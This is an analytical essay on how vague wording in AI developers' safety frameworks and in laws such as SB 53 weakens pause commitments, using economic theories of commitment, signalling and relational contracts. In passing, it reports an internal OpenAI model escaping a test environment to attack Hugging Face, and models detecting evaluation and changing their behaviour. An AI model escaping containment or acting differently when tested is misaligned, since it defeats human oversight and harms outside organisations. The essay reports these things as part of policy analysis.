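A larger fine increases the reward for vagueness unless it also makes departures rarer. If a $10 million fine cut the chance of a departure from 0.3 to 0.03, the saving from vague wording would go back to $120,000. But the developer would also bear the cost of keeping its promise more often, which it could avoid by promising less. Higher fines are therefore most useful when the law also controls what the framework must contain.

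Audits like Illinois's have a similar problem, since they expose breaches of precise promises but find little when a framework says only that the developer "may consider" something. A verifier who also pointed out unclear passages, as New York's pending bill proposes, would make vague wording more embarrassing to publish and so raise *K*. Outsiders can make breaches more likely to be detected even without an audit. About a week after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group accused the company of violating SB 53, though OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident in its compliance.

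An employee who blows the whistle could testify that everyone on the safety team understood "significant uplift" to mean 15 points. This evidence, which an ordinary audit may not provide, would help a court find a breach of the vague clause. That makes vagueness less valuable to developers even as the chance of detection rises. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects. Connecticut has since passed its own protections for whistleblowers at developers of the most capable models (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

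A good-faith defence for departures from a framework would make precise promises safer for developers. SB 53 offers such a defence for misleading statements but not for departures. With one, a developer that missed a numerical deadline for an honest reason would have a defence, so it would have less need to write "promptly" instead of a date. The defence would have to be narrow, because if a company could excuse any departure by saying it meant well, its precise promises would bind it no more than vague ones.

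Penalties for missing content affect the wording most directly, because a developer risks paying them even if it always follows its framework. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" could have this effect if its regulator defines how much detail is enough. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy it with pages about committees and review meetings without saying what would make it pause.

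Developers have tried to influence these features of the law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have removed much of the liability for departing from a framework, and therefore much of the reason to write one vaguely. It would also have reduced the state's power to enforce what developers wrote. A year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the act it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that wanted only to minimize its liability would have little reason to ask for this, unless it expected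 a stricter law anyway or wanted its rivals to face the same duties.

Developers have less need for vague wording if they can easily amend their frameworks. A developer that can replace "20 points" with "40 points" before releasing a model does not need to call the threshold "significant uplift" from the start. SB 53 makes this fairly easy, since the developer can announce the change after making it. Slowing amendments down or requiring approval for them would make existing promises firmer, but would also encourage developers to write vaguer ones next time. Outsiders can judge an amendment more easily than a reinterpretation of vague wording. They can see that a developer doubled its threshold just before a release and ask why, whereas a developer that reinterprets "significant" does not have to publish anything.

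## What discretionary wording does to if-then commitments

When a developer promises to pause at a capability threshold, the pause is hypothetical and the developer gives up nothing. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer has spent heavily on it, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release a similar model. The developer's leaders will then have strong reasons to go ahead, and wording such as "we may consider pausing" allows them to do so without breaking the commitment.

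### Why a company would tie its own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. He later applied the idea to people who expect temptation, such as smokers who throw away their cigarettes before the craving returns.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem can arise even if the decision maker's aims never change. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will not build dams there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, dams are worth their cost, so a government that always does what is best at the time will build them. People foresee this and build the houses. The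 government ends up paying for dams it never wanted, even though each of its decisions was sensible at the time.

A developer can face the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a believable promise to pause is worth $40 million to a company now because it attracts customers and staff. There is a 50% chance that a later model crosses the threshold. Pausing would then cost the company $60 million, while releasing the model would cost it $10 million in expected liability. If the company makes and keeps the promise, it expects to gain $10 million (40 − 0.5 × 60). If it makes no promise, it expects to lose $5 million (0.5 × 10). But once a model crosses the threshold, the company already has the $40 million, and releasing the model costs $50 million less than pausing. Customers and staff who foresee this will not believe the promise, so the company will not get the $40 million.

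The company therefore benefits from a promise that would be expensive to break. In this example, breaking it has to cost the company more than $50 million, far more than the fine for one violation of SB 53. Damage to its reputation or liability under other laws would have to make up the difference.

### Karnofsky's if-then proposal

Karnofsky worked with METR on the first proposals for safety frameworks in 2023 and explained the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer would delay development or release if a model gained a dangerous ability before the promised safeguards were ready. People who expected such models would have a plan in advance, and people who doubted they were coming could accept the commitment because it would cause little delay if they were right.

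In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalled three aims. Public targets would make safety work urgent inside companies, because missing them would be embarrassing. Companies would try out practices that lawmakers could later require of everyone. Testing against thresholds would help people agree about the risks. He wrote that a long voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal, and his 2024 proposal allowed escape clauses in case a less careful rival was about to pull ahead.

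On this account, a framework does not have to bind a company as tightly as Schelling's burnt bridge. But embarrassment also depends on wording, because missing a target can embarrass a company only if outsiders can tell that it missed.

### Three places where discretion enters

An if-then commitment consists of a threshold, a safeguard, and a pause if the safeguard is not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, leaves some discretion in each.

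- **Whether a model has reached the threshold.** Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met "if we determine that" models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically accelerating progress.
- **What safeguard follows.** For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic lists filters, access controls and security measures, then adds that "specifics may change". It does promise to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, so its discretion here has a floor.
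- **Whether to pause.** Outside a few situations that depend on what competitors do, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment".

Discretion in the threshold, the safeguard or the pause can undo the promise even if the other two are exact, because a developer that wants to proceed needs only one loophole. A developer might have to install a named filter, and pause without it, only "if we determine" that uplift is significant. If it never makes that determination, neither requirement applies. If the threshold is exactly 20 points and the pause is automatic, but the safeguard is "appropriate protections", the developer can install a weak filter, call it appropriate and continue. If only the pause is discretionary, the developer can admit that it passed 20 points without the filter, consider pausing, and decide against it.

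Some of the three kinds of discretion are easier for outsiders to see than others. A company that admits its model crossed a threshold and then declines to pause has to do so openly. If it instead decides that the model did not cross the threshold, outsiders may never learn that the question was close. Discretion over the pause therefore leaves the public better informed than discretion over the threshold, even if both lead to the same release.

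### Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic firmly committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if it could not meet the safety procedures for their level. The blogger thezvi reproduces the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

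Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the pause but made the conditions around it less exact. Anthropic stopped relying on tests named in advance and required staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It also replaced lists of specific safeguards with descriptions of what safeguards had to achieve. Finally, it widened the exception, so that Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

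The 2023 policy had also promised that Anthropic would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the website's main version history did not mention the removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that it could not change commitments at will because its board had to approve any changes. But the original promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which the policy did not include.

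Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the pause, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026. Anthropic turned its more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and kept a smaller set that it would apply regardless of what other developers did. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic previously started from strict safeguards that it might relax if rivals lacked them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

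Later revisions have mostly adjusted details. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research so that a model does not cross it if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress gives less cause to expect a runaway acceleration, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change may be sensible, but under it AI could do a very large share of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

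### The case for dropping the pause

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He begins his argument with the pressure he felt to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once that happened, and he saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, potentially for years.

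He also thought a pause would achieve little. He expected a long period in which a developer could neither show that its models were safe nor persuade others that they were dangerous. A company that stopped during that period would seem to be crying wolf, and some rivals would treat its absence as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

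Unreachable targets were also worse at motivating useful work. The ASL-3 goal of making models hard to trick into helping with weapons was difficult but possible, and Karnofsky believes it made many departments cooperate on work they would otherwise have neglected. The ASL-4 goals were so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came. He compared this to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

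Karnofsky's testimony about pressure is credible partly because it is awkward for his employer. But he also said that Anthropic had made no unreasonable calls, so he described a temptation that, by his account, had not distorted its decisions. Anthropic's published decisions are also inconclusive. It adopted the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 when it was unsure about biological risk, but when it was unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for AI research, it decided that the model had not. This is what one would expect if a company is more cautious when caution is easier. But crossing the research threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, not an automatic pause, and Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway.

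### The case against dropping it

The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, quoted by thezvi, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained in an online discussion that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that the company could never move them. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a commitment is supposed to hold when conditions are unfavourable, and argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit staff who cared about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation.

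Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded much of this. He said that no version had made clear what a "commitment" was, but that the early text and many employees' statements deserved criticism for presenting the commitments as much firmer than they were. In the numerical example, this corresponds to a company collecting the $40 million and then changing its promise before the $60 million falls due. The company can do this with good intentions, just as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example can build its dams for good reasons.

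thezvi also objected to the way Karnofsky used the public's anger. Karnofsky cited it as evidence that people had treated the policy as too sacred to revise. But a voluntary promise has no other enforcement: a company keeps it because people will be angry if it does not. Without that threat, thezvi doubted that a list of goals would make Anthropic invest enough in precautions. Karnofsky accepts that the incentive is weaker, but expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep the new goals effective.

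A pause can also warn other people. Williams and Freund argued that stopping work would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not get the same reaction. Chris Painter of METR worried that danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Both concerns apply even if Anthropic's managers judge every release honestly.

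Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy regardless of the consequences. Habryka called it unworkable and said the company should never have published it. Williams and Freund decided that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. The disagreement is mostly about what Anthropic owes to those who believed it, and how much anyone should trust its new promises. The critics have the stronger case on the first point, since even supporters of the change agree that the company failed to correct a false impression.

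### Was Deep Think a "material increase"?

Developers can exercise discretion over the threshold before anyone runs a test. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

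Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that the results supported the release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with separate safety documentation, which suggested to the group that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

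Google's two answers support different defences. One is that the old evaluations still applied, so the company did not need new ones. The other is that it ran new ones, in which case it may have kept its promise whatever "material" means, because the quoted clause calls for evaluations and does not mention publishing them. Google could also argue that skill at puzzles is weak evidence of skill with biological weapons, and that Deep Think should do better than the ordinary model because it uses more computation on each answer. Even so, a score that more than doubles is a material increase in the ordinary sense. A clause that required new published tests after, say, any 10-point gain on a named benchmark would have left much less to argue about.

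### Did OpenAI's July model reach "Critical"?

OpenAI's framework attached a much heavier consequence to its Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, OpenAI pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question of whether OpenAI had already reached that level. Escaping a test environment and breaking into a real company seems to come close to meeting one of the level's two criteria, a "novel" attack on a "hardened" target.

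But the wording also allows the opposite answer. Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target, and the method may not have been novel. One breach also does not show that a model can defeat "many" hardened systems, the other way to qualify. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reported that misconfigurations at an outside testing firm could explain how models escaped, which would make the escape weaker evidence of skill.

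OpenAI's ratings imply that the model that attacked Hugging Face in July was below Critical, so the pledge to halt did not apply to it. ITPro described Astra, which OpenAI flagged in August, as the company's first model to be rated Critical, and OpenAI stressed that Astra had played no part in the attack.

The pledge left discretion over Astra too. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI paused some work and slowed the model down, which is narrower than halting development. The halt was due to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the company could end it by writing the specification. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, which is when a company has most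 to gain from softer terms. Yet it also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, so its discretionary response still required some sacrifice.

### Hard triggers, soft triggers and the price of escape

If crossing a threshold triggers an automatic pause, the developer has a reason to measure badly. Discretionary wording weakens that incentive, but it also lets the developer ignore a good measurement. Suppose 100 models have crossed a threshold. Under an automatic pause, developers might admit this, and so pause, for only 40 of them. Under a clause that says "we may consider pausing", they might admit it for 90 but pause for only 30% of those, or 27 models.

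| Outcome for 100 dangerous models | Automatic pause | "May consider" pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer admits the danger and pauses | 40 | 27 |
| Developer admits the danger and continues | 0 | 63 |
| Developer does not admit the danger | 60 | 10 |

With these invented figures, the hard trigger produces more pauses but far fewer warnings than the soft one. The soft trigger does better only if someone else, such as a regulator, responds to the warnings by stopping more than 13 of the 63 models that continue. Karnofsky is pessimistic about governments, which makes such a response harder to count on. He could reply that a pause by one company prevents little harm anyway, so the warnings matter more than the pauses. Having an outside tester decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would ease the conflict, because the tester would lose nothing from a pause.

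Another compromise is an escape clause that lets a developer that has promised to pause pay to go ahead instead. In the earlier example, going ahead saves the company $50 million in an ordinary case. Suppose it saves $290 million when a careless rival is about to take the lead. If using the clause costs $100 million, the company will pause in the ordinary case and go ahead in the exceptional one. At a price of $20 million it would go ahead in both cases, and at $400 million it would pause in both.

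Under METR's original proposal, a developer that kept scaling because of its rivals would risk serious damage to its reputation. It would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anyone harmed later could quote that admission in court, which adds to the developer's legal risk. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required less of the company, which would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. Version 3.4 contains no general pause that would need an exception, and its condition, approval by insiders, is probably the least burdensome of the three. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals make its own risk marginal, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body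 meant to hold the company accountable, must approve the risk report.

Karnofsky leaned against keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its escape clause. He doubted that using the clause would cause useful alarm, and thought that staff could not work towards two incompatible plans at once. Williams and Freund added that the clause would tempt Anthropic to claim that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

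If a company has to pay to use an escape clause and skip a pause, its decision will depend on how much it would gain, which is a poor guide to whether the pause is needed. Going ahead might save the company $290 million because a reckless rival is close behind, or only because its model is unusually profitable. An escape clause should therefore also require someone outside the company to confirm the reason for using it, for example that the rival exists and lacks equivalent safeguards.

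## What outsiders cannot learn when all frameworks are vague

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer had a good reason to skip a particular pause. But a customer choosing between two developers, or an official deciding which to inspect first, often has little information beyond the developers' published frameworks. If a careful developer and a careless one both write that they "may consider pausing", readers cannot tell from the frameworks which developer is careful.

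### A promise only one developer can afford

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how a difficult action can convey information that a claim alone cannot. Any job applicant can claim to be capable, and employers have trouble checking. But if capable people find a degree easier to earn, it may be worth the effort for them and not for others. Employers can then use degrees to identify capable applicants, even if the courses taught nothing useful.

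A precise safety framework can show outsiders that a developer is careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for being careful is worth 5 to a developer. Writing a precise framework costs a careful developer 2, mostly for drafting and tests. It costs a careless developer 8, because it must either improve its practices or face the consequences of breaking its promises. The careful developer gains 3 by writing precisely and the careless one would lose 3, so only the careful one writes a precise framework. Economists call this separating. In the opposite outcome, pooling, both publish the same kind of document and readers cannot tell the developers apart.

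Uncertain science can lead careful developers to write frameworks as vague as those of careless ones, so outsiders can't tell the two apart. A careful developer may test a model thoroughly, place it below a threshold, and learn from a better test a year later that it was above. Suppose a precise framework earns this developer 5 but costs it 6, of which 4 is the average liability for such honest errors. The developer will then write vaguely. A good-faith defence that cuts the liability from 4 to 2 lowers the total cost to 4, which makes precision worthwhile again. The defence has to be hard to fake, because a careless developer that could use it to cut its own total cost below 5 would also write precisely.

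The size of the penalty matters for the same reason. Suppose precise wording costs either type of developer 2 units to write. Suppose also that a careful developer breaks its promise 20% of the time through honest error, while a careless one breaks it 60% of the time.

| Penalty for a breach | Cost to the careful developer | Cost to the careless developer | Who gains from a precise promise that earns 5 |
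|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.4 | Both, so the promise proves little |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | Only the careful one |
| 20 | 6 | 14 | Neither |
| 20, halved for honest error | 4 | 14 | Only the careful one |

Each increase in the penalty costs the careless developer three times as much as the careful one, so liability makes a promise better evidence that a developer is careful. But a penalty above 15 makes the promise unprofitable even for the careful developer.

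Anthropic has argued that the law makes promises more credible. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company's view that under SB 53 transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But a developer can still abandon a promise openly by publishing an amendment, and it can choose which document to put the promise in. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law, and that document overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework without replacing it. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy probably carries less legal risk, which makes it easier for a careless developer to copy.

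### When silence should count as bad news

The example assumes that a vague framework earns no credit. If readers think half of the developers with vague frameworks are careful, such a framework might earn 2.5. Precision would then add only 2.5, so a careful developer would accept a loss of 2 for it but not 4. In that case, the good-faith defence would restore the difference only if readers also treated vague wording as a bad sign.

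Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why developers might disclose their safety practices voluntarily. Suppose five developers have practices worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can prove its own figure at no cost. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, 60, so the developers at 80 and 100 reveal their figures. The remaining three average 40, so the developer at 60 reveals its figure too. The last two average 30, so the developer at 40 also reveals its figure. Only the worst developer stays silent, and everyone can infer that it is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

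Outsiders may learn little from safety frameworks because developers cannot easily prove their claims. In December 2026 OpenAI published how its models had improved in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed the measure as a basis for common capability limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. More disclosure may not solve the problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights and training logs would leave doubts.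 Rost hypothesises more broadly that disclosure becomes less effective as models become more capable than their overseers.

Unravelling also depends on readers knowing that the developer has something to reveal. When tests are immature, a company may leave a number out of its framework because it is hiding a bad result or because it has no reliable result. A careless developer can use the second reason as an excuse.

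Finally, a developer benefits from revealing its figure only if people read the frameworks. Suppose that proving a figure costs 15 and that only one customer in four compares frameworks, while the others assume that every developer is average. The developer at 100 would raise its standing by 40 with a quarter of its customers by revealing its figure, a gain of 10. That is less than the cost, so even the best developer stays silent.

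Leaving something out can make a company look better. Kathryn Spier argued in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling* (1992) that a party may omit a useful term because asking for it would reveal bad news. If a footballer asks a new club to guarantee his pay in case of injury, the club may suspect that he is likely to get injured, so he may not ask even if the guarantee would benefit both sides. In Spier's model, contracts are costly to write or enforce, and hidden information makes the parties leave out more terms than those costs alone would justify.

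A developer that published a detailed plan for recapturing an escaped model might likewise have seemed to expect an escape, at least before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By contrast, the omission of a promise to pause should make readers doubt that a company would pause, because a company that expects to keep such a promise has less reason to omit it. SB 53 reduces the stigma that Spier described by requiring every large developer to describe how it responds to safety incidents. Including that description no longer suggests that a developer expects an incident, although including unusual detail still might.

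### Who reads closely enough to reward precision?

After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers noticed that its threshold for AI research could be read two ways. AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" might double the overall rate of progress or only the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, five weeks later. The fix demanded almost nothing of the company, so it shows that developers respond to careful readers, but not that readers can make them accept a burdensome promise.

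Outside specialists have also judged how much OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company to do. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it clearly better than its predecessor, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reached the conclusion in its title by examining which actions the framework requires, encourages or only allows. Specialists like these can embarrass a developer, but they are not its customers or employees.

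Employees have more influence because a developer needs them and they can compare its framework with what happens inside the company. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees receive the company's unredacted risk reports. The evidence that staff choose an employer by the wording of its framework is weak. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* repeats a report that the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in early 2026 partly because of changes to its safety policy. That is one second-hand account, and the changes may have mattered to him for reasons other than precision.

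Insurers and corporate customers could lose money if a developer's safeguards failed, so they would have good reason to care how specific its framework is. An insurer could charge a developer less if its framework had checkable thresholds, much as it charges less to insure a building with sprinklers. There is little public evidence that insurers or customers treat developers differently on this basis.

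Governments that read frameworks as regulators also buy AI, and as buyers they may prefer fewer restrictions. City AM reported that in February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end Anthropic's Pentagon contracts unless it accepted new terms on military use of its model. The dispute was about limits on customers rather than the precision of a safety framework, but it shows that a large buyer can penalize a developer for keeping a firm commitment.

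### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some developers have a direct use for rivals' frameworks because their own commitments depend on what rivals do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three such commitments in an appendix. Two apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards, delaying if necessary. The third commitment applies more widely. If even one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to catch up, but will not necessarily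 delay.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Under a less noticeable passage, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, and this requires no public acknowledgement. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

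The developers' reason is that the public faces the combined risk from all models. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment for the same reason, arguing that if it alone stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged in February 2026 that this had not yet happened. OpenAI also argues that its own safeguards can reduce risk less once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without them.

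But if several developers have such clauses, they can all end up weakening their safeguards. Suppose three developers have safeguards of strength 10 and one cuts its own to 4. A condition like OpenAI's, which requires staying more protective than the other developer, would let the other two drop to 5. If the first then cut to 2, they could drop to 3. The least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and each small step might seem harmless.

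Clauses like Anthropic's second one can also keep safeguards low. If three developers each promise to adopt strong safeguards once the other two have them, all three can wait forever without breaking their promises. Vague frameworks make this more likely. Anthropic's promise applies only if it has "strong evidence" about its rivals, and Anthropic admits in its appendix that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell, so a rival's vague framework can stop the promise from ever taking effect.

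Williams and Freund worried that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports and public goals it includes. They welcomed the third commitment, to match other developers' better safeguards, because it could raise standards. It is the most useful of the three for this purpose because a single developer can trigger it, but that developer must describe its safeguard clearly enough for Anthropic to recognize it as better.

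### Signals other than wording

A developer can also show that it is careful by giving something up. OpenAI cites its pause in training and testing its most capable models. It says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether rivals had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for six weeks. These actions are more convincing than a sentence about pausing because they cost money. But Spence's argument requires the signal to cost a careless developer more than a careful one, and a month of lost training may cost both about the same. As InfoCom notes, TechCrunch linked OpenAI's pause to several safety incidents, so outsiders could read it as either caution or poor control. Anthropic says its delay had nothing to do with any incident.

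Giving outsiders access fits Spence's argument better, because they would find more problems at a careless developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company intends to place outside evaluators in its development teams. Anthropic's policy provides for reviewers with no financial interest in the company, who see almost everything in a risk report and publish their comments. But the policy requires this review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

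Developers could also agree on one set of precise terms, so that no company would lose business by being the first to adopt them. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks on a safety framework. Lawyers warned that coordination between the largest laboratories might count as restricting output under US antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested an exemption, which Lehane thought unnecessary. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected that stricter safety rules could let the leading companies set standards that protect their position. If all developers signed the same text, outsiders could no longer use its wording to tell careful developers from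 careless ones. They could still compare how well each company kept to the terms, but only if the terms were precise.

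## The case that reputation and repeated dealing can enforce vague promises

People keep many promises that no court would enforce. A supplier rushes out a spare part because it wants next year's order, and a manager pays a bonus she only hinted at because she wants her staff to work as hard again. Economists call this kind of understanding a relational contract, which both sides keep because they value their future dealings. If safety frameworks work this way, a developer that promises to act on "significant uplift" may still have to keep its word, because it will need the cooperation of staff, customers and officials next year. Whether the framework says "significant" or sets a numerical threshold such as "20 points" would then matter much less.

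### Why some agreements stay vague on purpose

In 1981 the legal scholars Charles Goetz and Robert Scott described a contract as relational if the parties could not reduce its important terms to well-defined obligations. They wanted courts to interpret "best efforts" in whatever way made the two parties best off together. According to Triantis, who calls their article foundational, Scott later appears to have lost faith in courts' ability to do this, partly because usually only the parties know the relevant facts. He came to favor keeping clear legal rules, which courts would apply, separate from flexible norms, which courts would leave alone. He thought a court that tried to enforce the norms would destroy the informality that makes them work.

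In a 2003 article, Scott examined cases in which courts had refused to enforce agreements because their terms were too indefinite. He argued that many of the parties could have written terms a court could check, but deliberately didn't. He explained their choice by reciprocity. Many people return fair treatment and punish unfair treatment even when doing so leaves them worse off, so the parties could expect each other to keep the agreement without a court. His explanation is probably the best support for the view that a developer's wording is secondary, since it gives a reason to leave a term open other than saving effort or avoiding liability.

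### When a promise enforces itself

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, modelled how this works. A supplier makes a good whose quality both sides can see but neither can prove in court, and the buyer promises a bonus if the quality is high. A buyer that takes the good and refuses to pay saves the bonus, but the supplier will never trust it again. For one party, the condition for keeping the promise is:

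*T* ≤ (*V* − *F*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

*T* is the one-time gain from breaking the promise. *V* is what the relationship is worth each year while trust lasts, and *F*, the fallback, is what the party can still earn each year after losing that trust. The discount factor *δ* is today's value of 1 received next year. The condition has to hold when the temptation is greatest, so a buyer that would pay small bonuses but not large ones cannot credibly promise the large ones.

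Suppose that future dealings are worth 1 a year and the fallback is worth nothing. At a discount factor of 0.9, future dealings are worth 9 in total, so a party keeps its promise if breaking it would gain 5 but not if breaking it would gain 12. At 0.7 they are worth only 2.3, and the party breaks its promise in both cases.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that future dealings never take place. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year that a rival will win outright and make the developer's reputation worthless, a factor of 0.9 falls to 0.72, and the future is worth about 2.6. If it believes the next two years will decide everything, it counts only those years, which are worth 1.7. A race also increases the temptation, since a few months' lead may be worth far more than usual. A company that expects to be selling AI to the same businesses in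 2045 has much more to lose. How well reputation restrains a developer therefore depends partly on how fast its leaders believe AI will advance.

### Experiments with unenforceable promises

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) tested these ideas in a laboratory market. Participants acted as firms and workers for 15 rounds. A firm offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 10, and a worker who accepted could then choose any level. Each unit of effort earned the firm 10 but cost the worker something. A firm that paid a wage of 50 gained 50 if the worker supplied an effort of 10 and lost 40 if the worker supplied 1.

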